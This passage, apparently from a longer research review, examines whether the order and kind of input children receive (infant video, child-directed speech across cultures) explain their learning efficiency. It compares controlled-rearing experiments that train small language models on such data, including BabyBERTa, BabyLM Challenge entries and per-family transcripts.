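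What children see also changes in a regular order as they grow. *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this order helps a machine learn. It used about 40 hours of video from each of three age groups: 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months. Some models trained on the videos in order from youngest to oldest, some in the opposite order, and others on a mixture throughout. Each model trained on the same number of frames in each stage.

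The models that started with the youngest infants' video did best on tests such as recognising actions in short clips. Sheybani and colleagues found the same advantage with other learning algorithms, and they attribute it to the slowness and simplicity of what very young infants see. A baby who can't yet sit up may look at the same face or ceiling for a long time, so successive frames are much alike. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* similarly reports that models recognised objects and judged depth better if their training began with images altered to resemble an infant's early vision.

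Aw and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained ZWM on one child's video in order of age. The ordered and unordered versions scored about the same. But the child was already nine months old when the video began, so it did not include the early months that had helped Sheybani's models. ZWM went through the ordered video only once, with clips shuffled within periods of five minutes to a day, so its similar score shows that it could learn from experience roughly as it arrives, without forgetting what came earlier.

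### What a recording leaves out

Like the partner in a yoked control, a model trained on a child's own video learns from choices the child made to suit the child's own gaps in knowledge. The model still benefits from some of these choices, because the child has already brought toys close and looked at them.

The model also lacks the child's movement commands, which Held thought the kittens that were carried passively in his experiment needed, and the inner ear's sense of movement, so ZWM has to work out from the images alone whether the camera turned or something in the room moved. Its results show that a learner can learn a good deal about how objects move without moving anything itself, although the children who recorded the video were moving things themselves.

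Finally, a model trained on a recording has no way to get the extra examples that would correct its mistakes. Vong's model confused "hand" with "sand", because people in the video mostly said "hand" when the child was playing in the sand. A child with the same confusion could hold up a hand and hear what a parent called it, but the model could only be trained on the same 61 hours again.

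## Does speech addressed to children help them learn language?

In many cultures, people speak to children more slowly, at a higher pitch, and in simpler, more repetitive language than they use with other adults. If this child-directed speech makes each word easier to learn from, it could help explain why children need to hear so few words to learn a language.

### How adults talk to children

Adults speaking to infants slow down, vary their pitch more and exaggerate their vowels, according to Zettersten, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication*. They also use shorter utterances and a limited vocabulary, according to Golinkoff (2015).

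In *A Longitudinal Investigation of the Role of Quantity and Quality of Child-Directed Speech*, Rowe (2012) measured parents' speech in 50 Chicago-area families by filming parent and child for 90 minutes at a time. When the children were 18 months old, the average parent said 3,523 words but only 397 different ones, so each word came up about nine times. Only 25 of the 397 were rare, meaning they were not on a standard list of words that fourth-graders know. Rowe's averages imply that parents' utterances were roughly three words long.

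In 2003 Thea Cameron-Faulkner, Elena Lieven and Michael Tomasello analysed what 12 English mothers said to their two-year-olds. About a third of the utterances were questions, and 45% of all utterances began with one of 17 words, so the children heard the same few openings over and over. Only about 15% had the basic English order of subject, verb and object.

### Do infants prefer it?

Child-directed speech could help by holding a child's attention. ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, tested whether it holds attention better than adult-directed speech, using more than 2,700 infants aged 3 to 15 months on four continents. Every laboratory played the same recordings of North American mothers speaking to infants and to adults, and measured how long infants looked while each kind played.

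Infants looked longer during speech to infants than during speech to adults, by 0.35 standard deviations. If looking times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen time for speech to infants would be longer than one for speech to adults about 60% of the time. Zettersten and colleagues compared this result with a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) that had estimated the effect at 0.67. They found substantial errors in the meta-analysis. After researchers corrected these and added newer studies, its estimate was also 0.35. However, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* reports that a handful of the ManyBabies laboratories found a preference for speech to adults.

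The preference for speech addressed to children was stronger in older infants and in those learning North American English, the language of the recordings. Infants may therefore come to like this speech partly because they have heard a lot of it. The experiment measured only attention, so it doesn't show that infants learned more from the speech they preferred.

### Are the sounds clearer?

Adults may also pronounce words more clearly for infants. *Lexical Tones in Mandarin Chinese Infant-Directed Speech* describes a study in which mothers speaking American English, Russian and Swedish made the vowels "ee", "ah" and "oo" more distinct from each other when talking to infants than when talking to adults. Other researchers have found the same in several languages but not in Cantonese. English-speaking mothers also don't seem to do this for more similar vowels, such as those in "sheep" and "ship".

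In 2015 Andrew Martin and colleagues compared a much wider range of sounds in a large collection of recorded Japanese speech. They found that pairs of sounds were slightly harder to tell apart in speech to infants than in speech to adults. This can happen even if the average vowels are further apart, because each vowel may also vary more. Suppose two vowels differ on average by 2 units on some scale, and each varies with a standard deviation of 1. A listener who draws the line halfway between them will mistake one for the other 16% of the time. If a parent increases the distance between the averages to 2.4 units but the standard deviation rises to 1.5, the error rate goes up to 21%.

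Parents may not be trying to teach sounds when they exaggerate their vowels. Kalashnikova, Carignan and Burnham (2017), in *The origins of babytalk*, measured mothers' tongue and lip movements as they spoke. The exaggerated vowels came from a raised larynx, which shortens the vocal tract, rather than from these movements. The researchers suggest that mothers raise the larynx unconsciously to seem smaller and less threatening. However, *Differential effects of speech situations on mothers’ and fathers’ infant-directed and dog-directed speech* found that parents exaggerated their vowels more for their infants than for their dogs, so the habit isn't just a friendly tone of voice.

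### The 30-million-word gap

Most research on whether speech addressed to children helps them learn language has compared families who talk to their children a lot with families who don't. The best-known example is a 1995 book by Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who recorded 42 American families for an hour a month over nearly two and a half years. Caregivers in the 13 families with the highest incomes said more than 2,000 words an hour to their children, and those in the six families on welfare said about 600.

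Hart and Risley extrapolated these figures to 215,000 and 62,000 words in a 100-hour week. Over four years, the difference of 153,000 words a week adds up to about 32 million, which became famous as the "30 million word gap". But the estimate extrapolates from an hour of observation a month to every waking hour of a child's first four years, and the lower rate is based on six families.

Studies after Hart and Risley's found smaller differences between income groups. Hart and Risley's professional families said more than three times as much as those on welfare. In a 2003 study, better-off mothers said about a third more than middle-income mothers. Dailey and Bergelson (2021) combined 19 studies and found a large difference between richer and poorer families in those that counted only speech to the child, but none in those that counted all the speech around the child. The dispute therefore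 depends partly on whether children learn from speech that isn't addressed to them.

### Speech to the child and speech nearby

Weisleder and Fernald (2013), in *Talking to Children Matters*, separated speech addressed to the child from speech the child overheard. They studied 29 infants from mostly poor Spanish-speaking families in the United States. Each infant wore a recorder at home for a typical day at 19 months. Software counted the adults' words, and Spanish speakers listened to each five-minute stretch and judged which kind of speech it mainly contained.

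Infants who heard more speech addressed to them had larger vocabularies at 24 months, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation for overheard speech was 0.25 and not statistically significant. The amount of speech addressed to infants varied widely between families, from 670 words in a ten-hour day to more than 12,000.

However, the study was too small to show that overheard speech is useless. With 29 children, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.13 to 0.56, and the top of that range is almost as high as the correlation for directed speech.

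Weisleder and Fernald also examined why directed speech might help. They showed the infants pairs of pictures, named one, and recorded how quickly and steadily they looked at it. Infants who had heard more directed speech did better, and this skill statistically accounted for about 40% of the link between directed speech and vocabulary. An infant who recognises "dog" quickly may have more time to work out the next word. If so, directed speech gives children better data and also helps them learn more from later speech.

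### Amount or variety?

Rowe tested whether the kind of speech matters as well as the amount. She filmed the same families when the children were 18, 30 and 42 months old, and a year after each visit she tested how many words the children understood. She controlled for the parents' education and the children's earlier vocabulary.

At 18 months, the number of words parents said was the best predictor of the child's later score, although the evidence was weak (p < 0.10). At 30 months, the variety of words mattered more. Adding it to Rowe's analysis raised the explained share of variation in scores from 52% to 61%. At 42 months, the best predictors were parents' explanations and talk about past or future events, such as reminding a child about popcorn at the cinema.

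This suggests that children need different things at different ages, but the variety and amount of speech are hard to separate because parents who talk more also use more different words. Coffey and Snedeker (2025), in *How strong is the relationship between caregiver speech and language development?*, found a typical correlation of 0.88 between the two in studies that reported both. Their meta-analysis found no significant difference between measures of amount and measures of variety or sentence length in how strongly they were related to language development.

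That analysis gives the best estimate of the overall size of the effect. It combined 323 correlations from 71 studies of 4,760 children, and the average correlation was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.29). At that correlation, a child whose parents talk more than about 84% of parents would be expected to score better than about 59% of children, compared with 50% for a child whose parents talk an average amount.

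Differences in parents' speech account for about 4% to 7% of the variation in children's language, depending on the measure. Coffey and Snedeker conclude that Hart and Risley's figure of 53% is an outlier, too far from the other estimates to be explained by a small sample alone. They suggest that Hart and Risley may have picked up other effects of income and education because they chose so many families from the two extremes.

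The true correlation could be somewhat higher than 0.24, because a short recording is a noisy measure of how much a family talks. If noise reduced the measured correlation by a third, the true value would be 0.36, which would still account for only 13% of the variation. The estimate could also be too high if studies with weak results went unpublished, and Coffey and Snedeker found signs of this in studies of word variety.

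### Genes, income and talkative children

Even this modest correlation may not all be due to speech. Parents who talk a lot may pass on genes that make their children good with words. Better-educated parents may also do many other things that help, such as buying books.

Rowe's data show how large this problem could be. Parents' education correlated at about 0.4 with how much they said and at 0.40 to 0.69 with their children's scores. If education affected both and speech had no effect, amount of speech and scores would still correlate at roughly 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. That is close to Coffey and Snedeker's average, which did not adjust for education.

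Children also influence how much their parents talk. In Weisleder and Fernald's study, infants who vocalised more heard more speech directed to them. When the researchers controlled for infants' vocalisations, the correlation between directed speech and later vocabulary fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. But they controlled only for how often the infants made speech-like sounds, and parents may also talk more to a child who seems to understand more.

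A few studies have controlled for shared genes, for example by studying adopted children. Coffey and Snedeker report that most of these still found a link between adults' speech and children's language, but there are too few to tell whether the link is weaker than it is between genetic relatives.

Trials that teach parents to interact differently with their children are better evidence of cause and effect. *The effects of parent implemented interventions* (Heidlage, 2019) combined trials involving children who had, or were at risk of, language problems. Children said more words when their parents learned to read books with them (an improvement of 0.37 standard deviations) or to use new techniques during play and daily routines (0.50). The number of words children understood did not improve significantly. These trials show that parents can affect how much a child says, but because they changed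 more than the amount of speech, they don't show that the number of words parents say causes the improvement. Children with language difficulties may also respond differently from other children.

### Children whom adults rarely address

If children needed a lot of speech addressed to them, those who hear little of it should learn to talk late. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, tested this in a farming community in southern Mexico. Mothers there carry young infants on their backs while they work, and people don't talk to children much until the children start conversations themselves, usually at about age one.

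*Early language experience in a Papuan community* reports on ten children, from newborns to three-year-olds, who wore recorders for 9 to 11 hours. In randomly chosen clips, they heard an average of 3.6 minutes an hour of speech addressed to them and 21 minutes an hour addressed to others. According to the paper, North American children hear about three times as much speech addressed to them, roughly 11 minutes an hour.

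Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019), in *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, reported an even lower figure for the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. Observers visited six villages and noted every half hour what each person was doing. They saw someone talking one-on-one to an infant under one in 18 of 1,546 observations, which works out to 0.7 minutes an hour. People spent about four minutes an hour talking to others who were present.

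Cristia and colleagues also converted older studies into minutes per hour:

| Infants | Age | Directed speech per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Under 12 months | 0.7 minutes |
| Guatemalan village | 8 months | 2 minutes |
| Guatemalan village | 16 months | 6 minutes |
| !Kung hunter-gatherers, southern Africa | 10 months | 6 minutes |
| Working-class families, Boston | 10 months | 6 minutes |
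| Middle-class families, Boston | 10 months | 10 minutes |

These numbers are only roughly comparable. The older studies counted any five-second period that contained speech, while the Tsimane observers recorded what was happening at a single moment and left out speech to groups. Another team used day-long recordings and estimated that Tsimane children hear up to 4.8 minutes an hour, about seven times the observers' estimate. The !Kung figure shows that infants in small-scale societies don't always hear less speech than infants in cities.

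The Tseltal children nevertheless seemed to learn to talk on time. Western children usually start babbling in adult-like syllables at about 7 months, say their first words at about 12 months and combine words soon after 18 months. All the Tseltal children aged 14 months or older already used and combined words. At about age one, 58% of the Tseltal children's vocalisations were speech-like, compared with about 60% in an American sample.

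This coarse test covered ten children, with a single child at most ages, and didn't measure how many words they knew. It could easily have missed a delay of a few months. Cristia and colleagues did not test the Tsimane children's language. Speech addressed to children also seems to matter where it is rare. In a Yucatec Mayan community, children who heard a wider variety of words in speech addressed to them at 24 months knew more words at 35 months.

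Tseltal children may make good use of the directed speech they hear. It reached a rate of 13 minutes an hour in the most talkative minutes of their day, which suggests that much of it comes in bursts of conversation. Children can also learn by overhearing others. *Input to the Language Learning Infant* reports that infants in both the Peruvian Amazon and Switzerland paid more attention to surrounding speech from older children than from adults. A baby with several siblings may therefore overhear a lot of speech it finds interesting.

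### Do parents adjust to what a child knows?

Directed speech would be especially valuable if parents matched it to what each child was ready to learn, as the ideal teacher in the mathematical theory does. Parents do adjust it in broad ways as children grow. In Rowe's study, parents said about the same number of words at all three ages, but the number of different rare words rose from 25 to 37 between 18 and 42 months. The share of utterances that were explanations, pretend play or talk about other times rose from 2.2% to 9.4%.

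Parents can also fit their words to what they think their own child knows. In 2021 Ashley Leung, Alexandra Tunkel and Daniel Yurovsky asked 41 parents to help their child pick out one animal from three. Parents gave more informative descriptions of animals they thought the child didn't know, and they adjusted as they learned during the game what the child knew. For example, a parent might say "the spotty one with the long neck" to a child who doesn't know the word "giraffe". The experiment tested only a short game with a clear goal.

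Whether simplifying speech helps is less clear. Coffey and Snedeker found a positive correlation of 0.21 between the length of parents' utterances and children's language, and no sign that it changed with age. If young children needed short sentences, the correlation should be negative, at least at first. The positive correlation could be partly because parents speak in longer sentences to children who already talk well, but it doesn't support the idea that the simplest speech is best for the youngest children.

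### How much of the data gap could it explain?

If children learn mostly from the words addressed to them, some learn from very few. One infant in Weisleder and Fernald's study heard 670 directed words in a day. At that rate, the child would hear 1.2 million directed words by age five, a fifth of Frank's low estimate for all the speech a child hears.

The Tseltal children give a rough idea of how much more a directed word could be worth. Suppose it teaches a child as much as *k* overheard words, and that how fast children reach milestones depends only on how much useful speech they hear. A Tseltal child's useful speech per hour is then 3.6*k* + 21 minutes. A North American child's is at least 11*k*, ignoring anything overheard, which makes directed speech look as valuable as possible. If the two groups really do reach milestones at the same age, these amounts must be equal:

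3.6*k* + 21 = 11*k*, so *k* ≈ 3

If the Tseltal children were getting a quarter less useful speech, they would reach a 12-month milestone at 16 months, a delay that such a small study might have missed. In that case *k* would be about 5. Either way, directed speech would be worth less than ten times as much as overheard speech, while the data gap is at least a thousandfold for most comparisons with current models.

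This estimate could be too low if the age at which children start to talk depends mainly on how their brains mature. Milestones would then be weak evidence about the value of speech, and directed speech could matter more for vocabulary, which does correlate with it. The estimate also compares directed speech only with other speech that a child hears. Overheard conversation comes with faces, gestures and visible events, so a child may learn much more per word from it than a language model learns from written text.

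## Do language models learn more from the words children hear?

Families who talk to their children a lot differ from other families in many ways, so it is hard to tell what the speech itself contributes. Researchers can avoid this problem with language models by training copies of one model on different text and comparing what the copies learn. This method is called controlled rearing, after animal experiments like Held and Hein's, in which scientists control what young animals experience.

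Every copy has the same structure, learns by the same procedure and, ideally, goes through the same number of words. Researchers often train several copies on each dataset from different random starting points to see how much scores vary by chance. If the scores for two datasets differ by more than that, the difference can be attributed to the data.

The result still applies only to that kind of learner. The comparison can also be unfair if researchers tuned the training procedure for one of the datasets, or if the test uses words that are rare in one of them.

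Most of these studies test grammar as BLiMP does, by whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing scores 50%.

### A small model that matched a large one

*BabyBERTa* (Huebner, Sulem and colleagues, 2021) trained a small model to fill in hidden words in transcripts of American speech to children aged one to six, 5 million words in total. The paper also introduced Zorro, a grammar test that uses only words from the model's small vocabulary. The model scored 80.5%, almost the same as the 81.0% of RoBERTa, a much larger model trained on 30 billion words.

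We can infer little about the quality of the speech from this near-tie. When Huebner and colleagues trained RoBERTa's own design on the same 5 million words, it scored only 59%. Most of BabyBERTa's improvement came from hiding all the words it had to predict during training, which raised the score from 56.4% to 80.5%. Normally, about a tenth of those words stay visible, so the model can copy them. The near-tie also depends on the scoring method: with one that hides each word of a test sentence in turn, RoBERTa scored 90.2% and BabyBERTa 78.0%.

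In a controlled comparison, Huebner and colleagues trained BabyBERTa on three collections of text of similar size. It scored 77.2% on a grammar test after training on speech to children, 73.0% after Wikipedia and 79.0% after news articles that professional writers had simplified for schoolchildren. The model trained on Wikipedia did worst on sentences involving questions. At least 40% of the sentences in the speech were questions, compared with no more than 1% in Wikipedia, so the speech may have helped mainly by containing more examples of what the test measured. The researchers had also tuned BabyBERTa on speech to children, which probably gave that speech an advantage.

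Two further experiments tested the order and variety of the training text. A model trained on speech to children and then on the simplified news scored 80.3%, while one trained in the opposite order scored 74.3%. Order made no significant difference when Wikipedia replaced the speech, so the speech seems to have prepared the model for harder text. A model trained on a mixture of all three kinds of text scored 83.8%, compared with 78.9% for one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia alone.

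### Twenty-nine million words

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, used a larger dataset and a different kind of model, GPT-2, which learns by predicting the next word. They trained it on three collections of about 29 million words each and set aside part of each to check progress. The first was the English part of CHILDES. The second was TinyDialogues, conversations between children and other people that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for the study. The third was a sample of the BabyLM Challenge's mixture of speech, children's stories, simple encyclopedia articles and other text.

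The model trained on CHILDES did worst. It scored 77.8% on Zorro, compared with 79.4% for TinyDialogues and 81.8% for the mixture. On a test of word meaning, its word-similarity scores had a correlation of 0.24 with people's judgments, compared with 0.41 and 0.42 for the other two models.

CHILDES is mostly speech to children aged two to five, and it contains broken sentences and transcription errors. TinyDialogues has neither problem and covers children up to age 15. But GPT-4, which wrote its conversations, had learned from vastly more text than any child hears, and the conversations may pass on some of what it learned. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) also argues that such conversations are not realistic.

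Feng, Goodman and Frank tested the effect of order by arranging the same two sets of conversations from the youngest child to the oldest, from the oldest to the youngest, or at random. The average Zorro scores for CHILDES were 73.5%, 74.2% and 74.8% respectively, so the natural order gave no advantage. Shuffling the lines within each conversation lowered the score by 0.4 points for CHILDES and 1.6 points for TinyDialogues. These differences are small, and the study used a single random starting point, so some may be due to chance.

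The lack of an effect of age order does not necessarily contradict Huebner and colleagues' result, because the two experiments changed different things. Huebner and colleagues' model moved from speech to written news, which is a bigger change than moving from speech addressed to a two-year-old to speech addressed to a five-year-old.

### The same test, opposite results

Later studies compared speech to children with Wikipedia in more languages. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) trained models in English, French and German to predict the next word or to fill in hidden words, using 2.3 to 4.3 million words of each kind of text. On the English benchmark BLiMP, child-directed speech and Wikipedia gave equal scores. On Zorro, the next-word model did better with child-directed speech (76% vs. 69%), while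 the fill-in model scored about the same with either.

In *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, Binyamin and Sulem (2026) trained BabyBERTa and a small RoBERTa on 2.5 million words of English or French. Both studies used CLAMS, a test of subject-verb agreement.

| Model | Language | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padovani and colleagues, next-word model | English | 60% | 71% |
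| | French | 64% | 80% |
| | German | 69% | 81% |
| Padovani and colleagues, fill-in model | English | 57% | 63% |
| | French | 59% | 69% |
| | German | 70% | 75% |
| Binyamin and Sulem, BabyBERTa | English | 59% | 50% |
| | French | 60% | 51% |
| Binyamin and Sulem, RoBERTa | English | 54% | 53% |
| | French | 62% | 53% |

The main difference between the studies is that Binyamin and Sulem's Wikipedia models barely beat guessing. Binyamin and Sulem used BabyBERTa's training settings, which Huebner and colleagues had chosen for speech to children. These settings may not suit Wikipedia's sentences, which average about 25 words in English, compared with six in the speech. The amount of text doesn't explain the disagreement, since the French datasets were almost the same size. The pattern in Binyamin and Sulem's study also reversed when they trained BabyBERTa on English and French together, with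 the model scoring 63% in English with Wikipedia and 54% with speech. The advantage they found for speech therefore probably depends more on the training settings than on the speech itself.

Padovani and colleagues also checked whether the test's words had favoured the models trained on Wikipedia. "Daddy", for example, occurs 7,028 times in their English speech to children and five times in their Wikipedia text. They wrote two new sets of test sentences using words found in both kinds of text, one based on how common the words are in speech to children and the other on how common they are in Wikipedia. Even on the speech-based set, the next-word models trained on Wikipedia scored higher than those trained on speech to children, by 9 points in English, 8 in French and 10 in German.

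One likely reason is repetition. About 28 of every 100 three-word sequences in the English speech were different, compared with 68 in Wikipedia. A model can predict a repeated phrase by memorising it, but it has to find a more general pattern to predict many different phrases. Parents also sometimes leave out verb endings when they talk to children, which gives the model bad examples of subject-verb agreement.

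Wikipedia's advantage was clearer on a test of meaning. Binyamin and Sulem further trained their English BabyBERTa models to answer questions about a passage. The model first trained on speech to children scored 23 out of 100, and the one first trained on Wikipedia scored 46.

Studies of how models form questions also disagree. To turn "The cat that is sleeping can jump" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the main clause's verb, rather than "is", which comes first. In a 2023 study by Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen, cited by Binyamin and Sulem, small models trained on speech to children came to prefer rules based on sentence structure with a tenth of the data they needed from ordinary text. In another 2023 study, cited by Padovani and colleagues, models trained only on such speech relied on word order instead.

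### Finishing a child's sentence

According to some theories, children learn to talk by picking up common openings, such as "Where's the", and filling in what follows. A test in which a model only chooses between complete sentences could miss this kind of learning, because the model doesn't have to produce a sentence itself.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, therefore tested how well models finish sentences. They trained the same model design, based on Meta's Llama models, on each of five collections of 10 million words. They then gave the models 100 sentence openings that were rare or absent in the training text, half from children's own speech and half from educational web pages. Another language model, whose judgments closely matched those of experts, classified each completed sentence as acceptable or not.

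| Training text | Acceptable sentences from children's openings | Acceptable sentences from web openings | BLiMP | Zorro | Agreement test (MultiBLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 73.8% | 58.6% |
| TinyDialogues | 91.4% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| BabyLM mixture | 80.9% | 37.5% | 67.4% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Web pages | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 76.6% | 91.0% |
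| Web sentences of up to six words | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 52.9% |

The model trained on speech to children finished sentences much better than the one trained on web pages, even when the openings came from web pages. It also learned sooner. After a tenth of its training, it finished "I like to play with my" with "toys", while the web-trained model produced "be a few of the world". The web-trained model produced acceptable sentences only after going through all 10 million words once. However, the web-trained model did better on all three tests that involved choosing between sentences.

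Sentence length accounts for some of the difference. The web-trained model's sentences were 15 to 20 words long, while models trained on conversations wrote much shorter ones. If every word had a 3% chance of making a sentence unacceptable, 81% of seven-word sentences would be acceptable but only 60% of 17-word sentences. The model trained on short web sentences also wrote short sentences, but only 59.9% of its answers to children's openings were acceptable. So training on speech helped in some way besides shortening the sentences, perhaps because the speech uses a small vocabulary in the same few patterns.

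The test measured only whether a sentence was acceptable on its own, not whether it suited a conversation or was interesting. Still, this is the strongest evidence that speech to children helps a language model, and it helps with something close to what toddlers need to do first, which is to say something short and correct.

### Twenty families

All these experiments pooled speech from many homes. *Baby Scale*, the 2026 study that compared the words children and models receive, also trained separate models on what individual children heard. Feng and colleagues used speech recognition transcripts from BabyView, the collection of head-camera videos, for 20 families who speak only English. The families' transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens and totaled about 2.8 million, roughly what a child in a talkative home hears in two or three months.

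Feng and colleagues trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, each in two sizes, and ran every experiment from five random starting points. The table gives the range of average scores across the four models.

| Test | One family (average of 20) | All 20 families |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (Zorro; guessing = 50%) | 55–58% | 63–67% |
| Word similarity (correlation with people's judgments) | 0.03–0.05 | 0.09–0.17 |
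| Properties of things, such as what a kind of animal inherits from its category (guessing = 50%) | 50% | 50–51% |
| Everyday world knowledge (guessing = 50%) | 50% | 50% |

Combining the families' transcripts gave each model about 20 times as much text as the average family provided. This raised grammar scores by 7 to 12 points but did not raise world knowledge scores. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversations at home contain too little about the wider world. Parents also have little reason to say that a dropped cup falls, since the child can see it, so a model trained on the transcripts would miss facts that the child could learn by watching.

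Models trained on TinyDialogues improved steadily on all four tests as their data grew from 10 million to 200 million words. Feng and colleagues think the artificial conversations may be richer and more varied than real ones. But the smallest TinyDialogues dataset was larger than all the BabyView transcripts combined, so the results don't show how models trained on equal amounts of each would compare.

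Mixing text from several families made little difference when the total amount of text was fixed. Models trained on text from two, five, ten or 20 families sometimes, but not always, beat a model trained on the same amount of text from the family with the largest transcript. Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families did differ by several points. Some of that difference was due to chance, because copies of one model trained on identical text also differed by a few points.

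To find out what made some families' talk more useful, Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of each dataset and checked which predicted the models' scores on everything except world knowledge. The feature that most often predicted scores was how strongly one word predicts the next. Others included the variety of grammatical sequences (such as an article followed by a noun), the share of words that occur only once, the number of conversations, and the number of words the child and the caregiver each said.

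Several of these features measure size. A family with a longer transcript will usually have more conversations and more words from the child, and its model will do better because it has more data. Measures of variety also depend on size, since a short transcript can contain only a limited number of sequences. With 175 features and only 25 datasets, about nine unrelated features would pass the usual 5% test by chance if the features were independent. The list is therefore a set of ideas to test, for example by making a transcript more varied while keeping its length the same.

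The study also used the models' word probabilities to predict when children learn particular words, but these predictions were no better than ones based on how often the words occur.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, change the learner and may train it on up to 10 million words in one track or 100 million in another. They can use the organisers' mixture or choose their own text. In the third edition, in 2025, the organisers' 100 million words included 29 million from CHILDES, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia, with the rest from recorded conversations.

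New model designs and training methods have won the BabyLM Challenge most often. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, let each layer of the network draw on a different combination of the earlier layers. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The 2025 winners included a diffusion model, which learns by restoring corrupted text, and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different inputs to different parts of its network (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Another winner learned partly by interacting with a larger model.

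The best models now do well on general grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that GPT-BERT scored 81% on the BLiMP grammar test after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority answer among people is correct 96% of the time. Models do worse on the rare constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from what children hear. GPT-2 scored 65% on a test of these after training on 10 million words.

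Winning models were also trained on little speech to children. It made up about 10% of the training text for the 2024 winner, which added educational web pages and synthetic textbooks to the organisers' mixture. According to Bazin and colleagues, the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used none. They found no consistent benefit from speech to children, or from transcribed speech in general, across the studies they reviewed.

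One of the most popular strategies has been to order the text from simple to complex, using measures such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, but this hasn't reliably improved scores. More successful curricula choose the next examples based on the model's current state, for example by picking those that most affect its predictions. This resembles active learning, because what the model sees next depends on what it has already learned. However, Bazin and colleagues note that these methods may not resemble anything a child does.

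Adding pictures hasn't helped much either. In the image track, half of the 100 million words are captions for 2.9 million images. No entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models, so the organisers used the same models again in 2025. Scores in the image track remained low that year. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the track's design may be partly to blame. Captions also match their pictures much better than parents' speech matches what a child sees.

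Models this small still couldn't reliably learn a task from instructions, as Frank had noted in 2023, so the organisers decided not to test them that way. They cite research suggesting that language models develop the internal mechanism for this only after training on 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, perhaps a hundred times what a five-year-old has heard.

Repeated text also doesn't count toward the word limit. Until 2025, entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked, and those who repeated it more did better. The rules now allow at most about ten passes through the text. The 2026 edition keeps this limit and adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

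### What a transcript leaves out

If the words children hear were unusually good for learning language, models trained on them should need far fewer words. Huebner and colleagues' model scored 4 points higher when trained on speech to children than on Wikipedia. GPT-BERT gained 5 points on BLiMP from ten times as many words, so matching that 4-point gain with more text would take roughly six times as many words. Based on the gains in *Baby Scale*, it would take roughly three to six times as many. These estimates are rough because the tests and models differ, but both are far below the gap between children and most current models, which is a thousandfold or more. Mueller and Linzen's result, one of the most favourable to speech, was a factor of about ten.

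The estimate doesn't cover finishing sentences, because the web-trained model in Bunzeck and Zarrieß's study was still far behind on that task when training ended. It also covers only written words. A transcript marks where each word begins and ends, but it leaves out pitch, pauses, gestures and what the speaker and child were looking at.

In a 2020 study that Padovani and colleagues describe, Lieke Gelderloos and colleagues trained models on recorded speech rather than text. The models had to connect the speech with its meaning. Speech to children helped them early on, but models trained on speech to adults eventually did better with new material.

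The sound of speech might help a child in a way that it can't help these models. Infants look longer when they hear speech addressed to infants, so they may take in more of it. A language model processes every word of its training text, so it gains nothing from speech that holds attention better. Short sentences may also help a child who can keep only a few words in mind, whereas GPT-2 can take in 1,024 tokens at once. Experiments on models therefore can't rule out that speech which is ordinary data for a model is good data for a child.

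Feng and colleagues concluded in 2024 that children's efficiency comes from better learning rather than better data. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the words children hear don't by themselves make GPT-2 learn as efficiently as a child. Bazin and colleagues allow that children may learn more efficiently because they start with different biases from language models, or because they use something in their experience that transcripts don't capture, such as who is talking to them.

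The parent's replies in a transcript were also responses to the child, not to the model being trained. When a child says "doggy" and the parent answers "Yes, a big brown doggy," a model trained on the transcript gets that reply at a point in training unrelated to its own mistakes.

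## What does a responsive partner or teacher add?

A contingent response is a reply that depends on what the learner just did and promptly follows it, such as a parent's answer to something a child says. To measure what contingency adds, psychologists give children nearly the same content and vary whether the speaker responds to them.

### Mandarin from a person or a screen

Young infants can tell apart speech sounds from any language, but between 6 and 12 months they lose much of this ability for languages they don't hear. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether a few hours of Mandarin could reverse the loss. They randomly assigned 32 nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes to hear either Mandarin or English. In 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks, native speakers read to the infants and played with them, making eye contact and using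 their names.

The researchers then played each infant a repeating Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to a similar one with a different consonant, a contrast that English doesn't use. The infants had learned that a mechanical toy would start moving if they turned their heads when the sound changed. Guessing would score 50%. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%. Only 10 and 11 infants finished, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from roughly 2 to 16 points. After about five hours of Mandarin, the Mandarin group did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives.

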